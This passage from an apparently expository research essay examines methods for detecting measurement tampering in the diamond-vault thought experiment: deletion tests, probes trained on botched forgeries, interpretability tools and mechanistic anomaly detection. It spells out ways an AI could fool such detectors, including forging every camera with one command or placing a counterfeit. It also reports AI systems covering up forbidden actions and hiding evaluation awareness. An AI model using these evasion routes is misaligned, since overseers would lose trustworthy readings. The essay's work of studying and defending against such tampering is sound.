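The table of eight subsets also shows that in Case C, deleting only the guard on the diamond switches both cameras to an empty pedestal. No single deletion does that in Case B, where removing the theft changes neither camera's image and removing a forgery changes only one. An owner could therefore clear a flagged plan if removing a single step changes every camera's image together, since that suggests that all the cameras are registering the same diamond.

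In 2022, the Alignment Research Center proposed a related idea, which was to trace the camera and pressure plate readings back to the earliest point where their causal histories overlap. The histories meet at the diamond being safe if the AI defended it, but not if a robber forged both readings. The Center would look for that point in an explanation of the predictor's forecast, but an owner who can only delete actions has to look for it in the plan.

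An AI that has stolen the diamond can easily imitate this pattern by forging the footage from both cameras with one command to a shared recorder. Deleting that command makes both cameras show an empty pedestal, just as deleting the diamond's guard does in Case C, so the owner would wrongly conclude that the AI had not tampered with them.

Giving each camera its own recorder would not stop an AI that uses a counterfeit diamond. Placing the counterfeit is a single step, and without it every camera would show an empty pedestal. A commenter on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* expected that the easiest way to fool a whole grid of cameras would be one action that fools them all, such as using a counterfeit. Adding cameras could therefore push forgers towards the forgeries that this repair fails to catch.

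The repair can also fail to recognize an honest AI. If two guards protect the diamond and either is sufficient, removing one doesn't change any camera's readings, so an AI with a backup guard would lack the sign of honesty that an AI with only one guard shows. A guarded camera differs from a forged one in that it still responds to the diamond, and the pattern of readings after deletions is only indirect evidence of that.

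### What the AI learns

Roger and colleagues hope to use a detector in training so that the AI learns not to tamper. They can tolerate some tampering early on if the detector catches enough of it to drive the rate towards zero. They also say that if they could tell a defended measurement from a forged one, they might be able to train the AI to protect its measurements from others. Training with the version of the test that deletes only the AI's steps would have close to the opposite effect.

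Suppose outsiders attack in 20 percent of training episodes. They always succeed against anything the AI leaves unguarded and never against anything it guards. Their forgeries are perfect. The AI gets a reward if both cameras show the diamond and the test doesn't flag its plan.

| What the AI does | Rewarded without the test | Rewarded with the test | Diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 80% |
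| Guards the diamond only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guards the diamond and both cameras | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Steals the diamond and forges both cameras | 100% | 20% | 0% |

As the bottom row shows, the test removes most of the AI's reward for forgery. An AI that forges still passes in the 20 percent of episodes in which a robber comes, because the robber also forges both cameras, and his forgeries replace any of the AI's that the owner deletes. However, a passive AI earns a reward every time, although 20 percent of its good results are false. An AI that defends everything earns a reward only 80 percent of the time, although all of its results are genuine, because it fails whenever it stops an outsider. It passes when no outsider comes, since its guards then make no difference.

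The defending AI and the passive AI would earn the same reward without the test, but the test favours the passive one, and increasingly so as attacks become more frequent. If outsiders attacked in half of all episodes, the defender would lose half its rewards. The owner would therefore be training most strongly against defence where it was most needed.

An AI that guards only the diamond also keeps its full reward. When a robber comes, he loops both cameras but can't take the diamond, which is Case E. If the owner deletes the diamond's guard, the robber takes the diamond and the looped cameras still agree, so the test flags nothing. Training therefore neither discourages nor encourages guarding the diamond itself, and if guarding takes any effort, the AI does better by doing nothing.

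The incentive gets worse if the guard on the diamond sometimes fails. Suppose it stops nine robbers in ten, so that robbers take the diamond in 2 percent of all episodes. An AI that defends the cameras loses its reward in those episodes, because the cameras show the empty pedestal. If the AI instead leaves the cameras to the robber, he forges the images to hide the loss, and the AI keeps its reward without tampering with anything itself. This difference in reward exists even without the test.

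These figures assume that the predictor can predict with certainty whether an outsider will attack. Suppose instead that the owner runs the test in advance and the predictor assigns a 20 percent chance to a robbery. The owner then has to decide whether a contradiction that depends on a robbery counts as plausible. If it does, the test flags the defender in every episode, including the 80 percent without a robbery.

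The owner could discard flagged episodes instead of withholding the reward. Roger and colleagues think it plausible that filtering out a fixed percentage of the most suspicious cases would prevent tampering in practice. But if outsiders can also attack the sensors, the filter would remove episodes where the AI defended the cameras against a robber, so the AI would never learn from them. Episodes where the AI did nothing and the robber hid the theft would stay in the training data with a full reward.

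## What the experiments tested and what they left out

A detector can also learn from real botched tampering, without anyone having to delete steps from a plan. In 2023, Roger and colleagues gave language models thousands of short scenarios, some with tampering that had only partly worked. They trained a detector to recognize this tampering from the models' internal activity, then tested whether it also caught tampering that had worked completely.

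The experiments used models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The experiments are now more useful as a guide to what a test should include than as a measure of how well a detector could perform.

There are four datasets. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome, which the detector doesn't see in training.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Outsider | How the probe did |
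|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | A diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | A robber | Well above simple baselines |
| Profit stories | An AI makes its profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | Hackers, in some stories | Best method tried, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | The last in a list of conditions is true of a text | Three features of the rewritten text | None | Above simple baselines, short of the ceiling |
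| Function correctness | A program is correct | Five to ten tests | None | Below simple baselines |

The text properties dataset is convoluted, as its makers admit. A rewriter follows a list of rules for changing a passage if certain conditions hold. If the last condition holds, the rewriter adds joy, some predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The measurements check whether the new text has features like these, but other rules on the list can produce similar features. The function correctness dataset is closer to ordinary software work, since a wrong program can pass every test. Neither dataset has cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence, so both are poorly suited to testing a method that depends on such evidence.

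### Programs with a protector and a robber

Each vault example is a short Python program that creates a list (the vault) containing one Diamond object. A protector's function runs, then a robber's, and then three checks test for a diamond's shine, a diamond's hardness and the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description. The diamond is safe if a Diamond object is still in the list at the end.

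Roger and colleagues illustrate a fake positive with a program in which the protector's code rewrites the shine check so that it always passes, rewrites the description to mention a diamond, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber's code then removes the diamond. This is the version of Case B in which a robber steals the diamond and the AI hides the loss.

Each program combines templates drawn at random from 29 "easy" and 76 "hard" ones. The trusted programs use only easy templates, because with those alone no measurement is positive once the diamond is gone. Each program has one to four actions by the protector and three to five by the robber. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 8,000 are real positives, 2,000 are fake positives, 7,000 have only negative measurements, and 3,000 have measurements that disagree.

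The protector and the robber act at random, so neither is trying to protect or steal anything. Either one's function can overwrite the vault or the code that computes shine and hardness. In the sample programs that Roger and colleagues print, one robber's function adds a stone as hard as a diamond. One protector's function blocks changes to the vault's attributes, which would stop a robber from later replacing the vault's checks. The data therefore probably include some accidental examples of Cases C and D, but nobody labelled them.

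### Stories about a profit target

GPT-4 wrote the stories, in which a company tells an AI to earn a set amount of money by a deadline and the AI sets out its plan. Each story stops before the AI carries out the plan. GPT-4 then predicts what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and following up on the AI's transactions. A measurement is positive only if the auditor sees enough profit and nothing suspicious. GPT-4 also supplies the "true" outcome by answering whether the account really holds the money.

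In one fake positive, the AI plans to copy the bank's website, trick the auditor into using the copy, and answer follow-up calls in synthetic voices. The trusted stories are all in very simple English, and nobody in them tampers. Roger and colleagues had many of the AIs in the untrusted stories earn money by hacking or forgery, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by looking for crime.

This dataset is much smaller than the vault dataset. Its validation set, the examples held back for scoring, has 675 stories, including about 88 fake positives and 108 real positives.

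### How the probe learns from partial failures

Roger and colleagues call their best method probing for evidence of tampering. It rests on the same hope as the plausibility test, that a badly executed forgery leaves contradictory readings, and it has five steps:

1. Train a language model on both sets to predict, from the text alone, each measurement and whether all of them will be positive. This gives the predictor.
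2. Freeze the predictor. For each example, record its activations, the long list of numbers it computes internally, at the point where it predicts whether all measurements will be positive.
3. Label every trusted example 1. Label an untrusted example 0 if its measurements disagree, and set aside all other untrusted examples.
4. Train a linear probe, which gives each number in the list a weight and adds up the results, to tell the two groups apart.
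5. Use the probe to score the untrusted examples in which every measurement was positive.

If *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for example *x*, the probe's score is

*s*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*),

where *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses *w* and *b* to bring the score close to 1 on trusted examples and close to 0 on contradictory ones. For the vault, that means 5,000 programs against 3,000.

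The probe never gets a labelled example of a complete forgery. Step 5 works only if a complete forgery and a partial one look alike in the predictor's activations, at least along the direction the probe has found.

The score for the whole method is the Real vs Fake AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one real positive and one fake positive at random. The AUROC is the probability that the real one gets the higher score:

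AUROC = P(*s*(real positive) > *s*(fake positive)).

Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On the vault data, with a 350-million-parameter predictor, the probe scored 0.93, so it ranked about seven pairs in a hundred in the wrong order.

An owner who wants to use the probe also has to choose a cut-off. Roger and colleagues chose theirs by fitting two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, aiming to let through 5 percent of fake positives. The cut-off let through 3.8 percent, a good result for a method that never used the true outcomes. But a strict cut-off also rejects genuine outcomes. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would reject about 38 percent of real positives at the cut-off that let through 3.8 percent of fakes. The actual share may be lower, but the owner can't tell from the AUROC alone how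 many genuine successes would go unrewarded, or which ones.

### How good were the results?

Roger and colleagues compared their methods with two simple baselines, one that trained a detector on the trusted set alone and one that treated all the measurements as correct. As an upper bound on performance, they also trained a probe on the true outcomes, which no real owner would have.

The paper contradicts itself about how close its methods came to the ceiling on the vault data. It says in its results that four methods beat the baselines but none comes close to the ceiling, while in its summary table and discussion it says that four do come close. The ceiling is shown in a chart but not stated in the text, so the figure of 0.93 is a better guide than either description. The discussion also reports near-ceiling results on the stories. That seems to be a slip, since the detailed results and the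 table both put every method well short of the ceiling there.

The probe also did about as well on programs built from templates absent from its training data, and it stayed accurate as the ratio of fake to real positives varied. But when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores hardly changed. They suspect that the predictor mostly finds patterns in the data that have little to do with what it had already learned about Python. Such a predictor may not track the diamond's location in a way that would carry over to a real vault.

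Exclusion fine-tuning, another of their methods, trains the model to predict individual measurements from every example. It also trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted examples where they were, because some of those are forged. This is meant to make the joint prediction depend on whatever the model computes about the diamond rather than on clues about tampering. The method scored 0.89 on the vault dataset but did poorly on the others. A simpler version that left those untrusted examples out of training altogether scored 0.90 on the vault, so Roger and colleagues doubt their explanation for the result.

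Other researchers seem to have made little use of the datasets. One person retrained the vault predictor and released it for others to build on. Another found the benchmark useful and was disappointed that so few people had used it.

### The half of the vault data that nobody scored

Roger and colleagues left out of the validation set the real positives in which at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. They did this because a detector of either diamonds or tampering would be enough for setting rewards. These programs made up half of their generator's output, and they stayed in the training set.

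The exclusion removes all of Case E, where somebody forged the readings but the diamond stayed in place, and part of Case C. A Case C program is kept if the protector's code blocks the theft and every forgery, because each measurement still depends on the diamond. It is excluded if the code saves the diamond but blocks only two of the three forgeries. In practice, an owner would probably encounter this kind of imperfect defence most often.

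Some harmless programs are also excluded. In one real positive that Roger and colleagues print, the protector's code adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber's code takes the glass instead of the diamond. If the robber had taken nothing, the glass would still be in the vault and the shine check would have passed with or without the diamond, so whether this decoy counts as a forgery depends on whether the robber takes it.

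A detector of diamonds and a detector of successful tampering would both score perfectly on the remaining test, so a score of 0.93 doesn't indicate which of the two the probe resembles. The owner may not care about the difference while only the AI can tamper, but once a robber can tamper too, the two detectors disagree about every example of Case E.

The contradictory examples that the probe learns from could also include failed defences. Suppose a protector's function locks the vault's checks against changes, but the robber's code still takes the diamond and leaves a hard stone in its place. The hardness check passes and the other two fail, so the program goes into the "tampering" group even though it contains the lock. With enough programs like this, the probe could learn to treat the lock as a sign of tampering. This is the same objection as the one to the plausibility test, except that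 here the problem would come from the training data.

### Hackers who make the AI look bad

Outsiders appear in some of the untrusted stories. In one prompt, a group of hackers decides "on a whim" to make the auditor believe the AI has missed its target. They plan to alter the figure on the bank's website, intercept the auditor's call and forge the transaction records. The AI doesn't know about the hackers, so it can't defend against them.

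If the hackers succeed completely against an AI that made its money, the story is Case F. All its measurements are negative, so it isn't used to train or evaluate the probe. If they fool only one or two of the auditor's checks, the measurements disagree, and the story serves as a training example of tampering even though the AI is honest. If they fail at everything and leave no trace, the story is a real positive, and the probe should give it a high score despite the hackers. Roger and colleagues don't report how the probe scored such stories.

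In the experiments, GPT-4 was asked whether the auditor would find strong evidence of tampering by "some entity". This wording doesn't distinguish a hacker's interference from the AI's. Using the answers as extra evidence made little difference to the results.

An easier variant of the dataset has no hackers, and the probe solved it as completely as Roger and colleagues could measure. This result can't be attributed to the missing hackers, because the variant differs in other ways. The AI's ways of earning money seldom sound like tampering, and the trusted set is much broader, since it includes any story that contains none of 14 telltale words such as "hack", "fake" or "auditor". There are also smaller differences in the prompts. An experiment to measure the hackers' effect would have to remove them and change nothing else.

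The probe failed on a different variant, in which each text states whether the auditor's findings will conflict and whether evidence of tampering will turn up. In training, evidence will turn up in all of the contradictory stories and none of the trusted ones, so a probe can separate the two groups by detecting evidence instead of tampering. Such a probe would classify a complete forgery as trusted, because no evidence will turn up there either, and this seems to be what happened.

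Roger and colleagues concede that no real plan would include such a statement. But a capable predictor might not need one, because it could infer whether overseers will notice something. Training a whole new model instead of a probe on the predictor raised the AUROC back to between 0.90 and 0.95 in some versions. The team attributes this to the predictor's earlier training, which made it attend to whether evidence would appear.

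### Scores for each case

Researchers have yet to score Cases B, C and D separately. The vault programs would suit this experiment well, because researchers can rerun a program as often as they like with one function emptied.

Researchers could build the cases on purpose. For Case B, only the protector's function would get templates that forge measurements, and for Case D, only the robber's function would. For Case C, the robber's function would get these templates and the protector's function would get templates that block the forgeries. To confirm an example of Case C, researchers would empty the protector's function and check that the theft and all three forgeries then succeed. They would also remove the diamond after a complete run and check that every measurement turns negative, which would show that the defence left the measurements working.

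The results would show what a probe has learned. Four possible detectors would score the cases as follows, where a high score means the example looks genuine.

| What the detector responds to | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is missing | High | Low | High | Low | High |
| Somebody tampered successfully | High | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Somebody tried to tamper | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
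| The AI tried to tamper | High | Low | High | High | Low only if the AI did it |

All four detectors get a perfect AUROC when tested only on Cases A and B. Case C shows which detector penalizes an AI for stopping a robber. Case D shows which detectors protect the owner against false footage and which one only measures the AI's honesty.

A pooled score can hide a failure on Case C almost completely. If *p* is the share of real positives that belong to Case C, then

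overall AUROC = (1 − *p*) × (AUROC without Case C) + *p* × (AUROC on Case C).

If one real positive in 20 belongs to Case C, and the probe scores 0.5 on those (no better than chance) and 0.95 on the rest, its overall score is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.93. This matches the published figure for the vault, so that figure is compatible with the probe failing on Case C, though it doesn't show that the probe does fail there.

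An experiment would also have to vary the training data. One probe could be trained only on forgeries that the AI botched, and another on botched forgeries by anyone. If the objection from defended sensors is right, the second probe should do worse on Case C. The first might do better, but to train it in practice, an owner would need to know who caused each contradiction, which is a large part of what the owner wanted to find out.

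New prompts would be enough to generate stories for Cases C and D. In a Case D story, an embezzler could empty the account and forge the bank's website to hide the theft. If the AI noticed and stopped him, the story would be Case C.

Roger and colleagues point out that asking a language model for the truth would solve at least some of their datasets, and a current model could probably read one of the vault programs and name the culprit. They ruled out asking because they wanted to imitate a future in which the AI understands things that people can't check. A new experiment would need the same rule or much harder scenarios. They also wrote all the tampering by hand or by prompt, and no AI in their tests had a reason to evade the detector. They recommend training an AI that does have one. If outsiders can also attack the sensors, the robber would need training too, since a robber who acts at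 random doesn't adequately represent one who knows how the detector works.

### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can now get much more from a model's activations than a single score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the description has to carry real information. It doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they became more informative as training went on.

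In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it knew it was being evaluated, although its written output didn't mention this. The vault's owner also wants to find knowledge that a model holds but doesn't report. In these cases, however, the knowledge was about the model's own situation, not a third party's attack on a sensor.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They found it more reliable than earlier versions at revealing the intermediate facts a model uses in its reasoning. If the predictor works out whether a robber has reached the second camera, that would be an intermediate fact of this kind.

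In December 2025, Anthropic presented activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. These come closest to the reporter in the original work on eliciting latent knowledge, since an owner could ask one directly who changed the picture. But they may have the same problem as the reporter and learn to give the answer a person would give.

The introspection adapters described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in April 2026 train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. An adapter might reveal that an AI tends to loop footage, but it wouldn't show whether the AI did so on a particular night. An outsider's forgery isn't a behaviour the AI learned, so it falls outside what an adapter reports.

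Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has since moved further towards practical uses of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading models' written reasoning may catch less as they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

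The team also investigates incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its circumstances led it to act. The investigators already know that the AI did it and want to know why, while the owner of the vault has a picture of a diamond and doesn't yet know whether anyone tampered with the sensors.

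None of these results shows that a tool can distinguish an outsider's tampering from the AI's, or a forged camera from a defended one. The tools could be tried on the vault programs or the stories once someone labels Cases B, C and D. A written description might well do better than a single score because it can mention a robber, but it can only include what the AI has inferred. If a thief in Case D has fooled the AI as well as the cameras, the AI's activations contain no record of the theft for any tool to read.

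## Asking whether the readings came about for the normal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano set out for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, needs only examples of normal cases, whereas a probe trained on botched forgeries needs examples of tampering. The owner first works out why the predictor forecasts good readings in the trusted set, where nobody tampers. When the predictor forecasts good readings for a new plan, the owner checks whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, the owner treats the plan as suspicious, even if nobody can say what is wrong with it.

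In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on the method with Christiano, compared it to quality control. A manufacturer who can't list every possible defect can still measure each part and set aside any that are far from average. The vault's owner can't screen the footage this way, because forged footage looks average, so the owner has to look for something unusual in how the predictor arrives at its forecast.

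### What the explanation has to explain

For the cameras to show a safe diamond, millions of pixels have to be right, views from different angles have to agree, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. Random pixels would almost never produce this pattern, so there must be a reason the predictor keeps forecasting it.

One explanation is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, and real diamonds tend to stay where they are. Christiano sets this kind of explanation aside. It wouldn't help detect forgery, since learning to be accurate also explains why a well-trained predictor forecasts forged footage. He wants a mechanistic explanation, which starts from the numbers inside the predictor and shows how its computation produces the pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms,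 so each frame resembles the one before.

This explanation fails if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays steady, but only because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light the same way. The explanation also fails if he feeds the camera a false picture, because the camera is no longer picking up light from the pedestal. Christiano argues that it would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them far, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that somebody engineered to leave no visible change. He suspects that no robber could steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason.

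Let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in situation *x*, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted set. For a new situation *x*\*, the owner asks how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary within the trusted set. A snowstorm could make *x*\* very unusual without changing those mechanisms, and the method should not raise an alarm in that case.

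This method examines where the readings come from, so it could detect a robber forging both cameras while the AI does nothing (Case D). The test that deletes only the AI's steps misses this case. The method would also flag Case E, where the diamond is safe but the picture comes from a loop.

### Three routes to a safe-looking diamond

Christiano considers three ways in which the diamond can appear safe:

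1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them.
3. Somebody forges the readings.

The owner wants to accept a successful defence and reject a forgery. Christiano thinks the method can probably tell them apart, but it may also distinguish a successful defence from a quiet night. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, all of its good readings came from quiet nights, so a defence is as unfamiliar as a forgery. The method may then "work too well", as he puts it, and flag a creative defence as readily as tampering.

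The plausibility test also flags defenders, and more data would not change that. Here the defence is merely unfamiliar, so better examples might help.

### How rare is too rare?

Even if nobody tampered in the trusted set, the predictor may have given tampering a small probability, so a full explanation of its forecasts will include some routes that involve tampering, and the owner doesn't know which ones they are. Christiano proposes choosing a tolerance, ε, larger than the total probability of all the bad routes, and being suspicious of anything the owner could leave out of the explanation within that tolerance.

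Suppose there are *N* separate routes to a good reading, with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub>. A set of routes *S* is "plausibly good" if

Σ<sub>*k* in *S*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub> ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*N*</sub>).

The owner flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set doesn't explain the reading.

With ε = 0.01, a plausibly good set must cover at least 99% of the good readings. The table compares two trusted sets that differ in how often the AI had to stop a robber.

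| Routes left out | Quiet 0.97, defence 0.029, forgery 0.001 | Quiet 0.994, defence 0.005, forgery 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Forgery | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Defence | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| Defence and forgery | 0.970 | 0.994 |

In the middle column, the owner can leave out forgery but not defence, since 0.971 is below 0.99. The rule therefore flags a forgery and passes a defence. In the right-hand column, the owner can leave out defence as well, so the rule flags both. The AI's defence is equally good in the two columns, which differ only in the number of robberies.

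When the routes are separate, as they are here, the rule tests for rarity by flagging any route that accounts for a share of ε or less. It gives the right answer only if forgeries make up less than ε of the good readings in the owner's trusted set and successful defences make up more than ε.

That is a problem if the owner collected the trusted set at a closed site to keep robbers out, because the set then has no examples of a successful defence. The owner would have to stage robberies, perhaps by hiring people to attack the diamond and the cameras, and confirm each time that they had failed. In the example, more than one in a hundred good readings would have to come from nights when a staged robbery failed.

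Even this may not be enough if there are many kinds of defence. Suppose the 0.029 in the middle column consists of 29 different defences, each with a probability of 0.001. The owner can leave out any one of them, so the rule flags them all. In Christiano's extreme version, a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects looking stable and ε is one in a billion, so none of the mechanisms can be distinguished from tampering.

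He thinks such false alarms are manageable if new cases resemble the trusted ones. The owner could reduce ε, or ask the AI for plans that rely on familiar routes in about the usual proportions. But the owner can't ask the same of a robber, whose choice of attack strongly influences which defence the AI needs.

Xu's estimate of the false alarm rate similarly assumes that new cases come from the same source as the trusted examples. If an owner has a million trusted examples, flagging everything unprecedented should then cause a false alarm only about once in a million cases. The assumption may not hold when there is a robber, because a robber who knows which attacks the AI has already seen has a strong reason to try a different one.

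Christiano adds that the owner could look more closely at flagged cases rather than treat each flag as a verdict. This is reasonable for a vault that faces one attempted robbery a year, but less so for a bank whose systems face attacks all day.

### Asking why two sensors agree

Filan put the difficulty to Xu with an example in which the devil appears and says that the AI can keep the diamond safe only by beating him at chess, which the AI has never had to think about before. Xu replied that the owner should want the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but to be in the vault for any reason. The owner can therefore ignore the chess game, which explains only why the diamond is still in the vault, and check whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

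With only one sensor, Christiano sees no way to separate these two parts of the story, because the diamond being safe is just one of many events that lead up to the reading. A second sensor helps because the two readings agree more often than they would by chance. In Xu's example, the diamond is there half the time, so a camera and a scale each give a positive reading half the time. If the readings were unrelated, both would be positive a quarter of the time, but both are positive half the time because they respond to the same diamond.

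If the diamond is there in a fraction *q* of trusted cases and both sensors are accurate, the covariance of their readings (how far their agreement exceeds chance) is *q* − *q*<sup>2</sup>. This is 0.25 when *q* is one half and zero when the diamond is always there. The trusted set must therefore include some cases in which the diamond is gone and the sensors correctly show it. Otherwise, there is no agreement beyond chance to explain.

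The Alignment Research Center's refinement uses a camera and a pressure plate. The owner looks for partial explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the cases in the trusted set where both readings are good, and that also account for each reading separately in the new case. From these, the owner picks the one that explains the least about why the two readings are good together. If it leaves their agreement unexplained, the owner flags the case.

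If a robber forges both readings, his tampering explains each one. But joint tampering was rare in the trusted set, so the owner can leave out the link from tampering to the agreement between the readings. Without that link, the agreement is unexplained, and the owner flags the case.

Now suppose the AI stops a theft. Each reading is good only because the diamond is safe, so the owner has to keep the link from the defence to the diamond. The owner also has to keep the link from the diamond to the agreement between the sensors, since most of the trusted set depends on it. These two links together explain why both readings are good, so the case passes even if defences were rarer than ε.

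The refinement could also catch a counterfeit diamond, which defeats the simpler idea of looking for one step that changes every camera. A counterfeit affects both sensors, so their histories meet. But the owner can drop that meeting point because the trusted set doesn't depend on it. Exclusion fine-tuning, which Roger and colleagues tried on the vault programs, rests on a similar intuition. Christiano thought the refinement was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but put it aside until he knew more about how explanations would work.

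### An AI that guards both cameras

In Christiano's example, the AI defends the diamond and leaves the sensors alone. Neither he nor Xu discusses what happens if it defends the sensors too, so the argument here extends theirs, and nobody has tested it.

Suppose that a robber goes after the diamond and two cameras, and the AI stops him at all three (Case C). Each camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there and the camera still works, but the cameras work only because the AI guarded them. The two readings therefore have two common causes, the safe diamond and the AI's decision to guard the cameras. Because of the trusted set, the owner must keep the link from the diamond, but may not have to keep the link from the AI's decision.

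Suppose the AI had to save both cameras in 0.5 percent of the trusted cases with good readings. A partial explanation can include the AI's effect on each camera but treat the two rescues as unrelated. Under that explanation, the probability of both rescues happening on the same night is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000, when the true figure is one in 200. This mistake affects about 0.5 percent of the trusted cases, which is within a tolerance of 1 percent, so the owner can use the explanation on a new case. If the robber attacked both cameras that night and both still work, the explanation fails to account for it, and the refinement flags the AI that defended them for the same reason it flags a forger.

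Whether this happens depends on how the explanation describes a guarded camera.

| New case | What the explanation includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops a theft and nobody attacks the cameras | The diamond is safe | Passes |
| A robber forges both cameras | He tampered with each camera | Flagged |
| The AI guards the diamond and both cameras | The diamond is safe and the cameras work | Passes |
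| The AI guards the diamond and both cameras | The diamond is safe and a guard saved each camera | Flagged if such rescues were rare |

The last two rows describe the same night. Xu's rule of thumb is to flag anything that was constant in training and has since changed. He applies it to an AI that checks every day whether day 50 has arrived and plans to attack when it does. He admits that the rule might also flag an AI for seeing the year 2024 when all its training data came from earlier years. A guarded camera is harder to classify than either case, because it works as it always did but for a new reason. Deciding whether the guard causes the reading or is only a condition for it requires a theory of causation.

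The owner could avoid the problem in this example by staging more attacks on the cameras, until successful rescues made up more than 1 percent of the good readings. As with defences of the diamond, staging more attacks helps only against attacks similar to the staged ones.

### New cures, nanobots and misleading explanations

Some readers of the Alignment Research Center's post doubted that "the normal reason" would be much use in the cases that matter most. Vaniver, a commenter, pointed out that people often want an AI to do something new, such as cure a cancer that nobody has cured before. A new drug can't work for the normal reason if there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient can be healthy for a new reason, as long as they appear healthy on camera for the normal reason. He was more confident that the research was worth doing than that his strategy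 would achieve this, and argued that researchers should first solve the problem in cases without such novelty.

That order of work makes sense for an AI whose tasks stay much the same, but an owner who has to deal with outsiders can't postpone novelty, because the outsiders introduce it.

In Matolcsi's example, a robber builds a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots holding the diamond, which falls back into place before it can leave the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would class this as normal and sensor tampering as abnormal. With the two-sensor refinement, we could treat the battle as part of why the diamond is there, and so ignore it. But the diamond has moved, so even the usual explanation, that a stable object is in front of a camera, no longer quite fits.

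He expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different type of drill, while others at ARC thought only something more outlandish would cause them. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm that either side could make predictions about.

Ramana Kumar, another commenter, worried about the opposite error, in which the method fails to flag a theft. The explanation describes the predictor's computation, which may use concepts that don't match ours. In the trusted set, a group of circuits might behave like a belief that objects stay put, then give the same forecast in a new case where the diamond is gone. The forecast would come about for the normal reason even though the diamond wasn't safe.

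Christiano answered that the owner checks every partial explanation that accounts for the trusted set, and flags the new case if even one of them fails on it. He asked for a concrete example specifying what happened in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuits would respond to that event as they would to an ordinary night. He couldn't construct one himself, and tentatively believed that it was impossible.

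Kumar then objected that this made the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, and the approach seems to define knowledge in a way that rules this out. Christiano disagreed, saying that researchers could look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors and for which no explanation separates the tampering from the normal reason. They could also test a finished method on backdoors, hidden triggers that somebody has trained into a model to make it misbehave. This is a fair answer in principle, but the dispute is hard to settle because those tests need a working definition of "explanation" and there isn't one.

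### Primes, and numbers that pass for primes

The method also assumes that if two mechanisms can produce the same output, there is an efficient way to tell which one did. Christiano asked for counterexamples in a comment on the post, and gave a test for prime numbers as an illustration. The test picks a number *x* and checks whether *x*<sup>*n*</sup> and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, the number being tested. Every prime passes for every *x*, but so do some numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

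A small change to the test detects them. If *n* is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. For 561, 2<sup>35</sup> leaves a remainder of 263, and repeated squaring gives 166, 67 and 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, but its square leaves a remainder of 1, 561 can't be prime.

Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms lacked an efficient test to separate them, but he had no general argument that such a test must always exist. Even if the test exists, it may be hard to find. For example, if somebody scrambles a program that outputs 1 when either A or B is true, a short test can still determine which was true, but finding that test requires unscrambling the program.

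A general method for telling apart the mechanisms that produce sensor readings would help greatly against forgeries. It wouldn't protect an honest defender, because it could also tell a clever defence from a night without an attack, and the owner would still have to decide which mechanisms to accept.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

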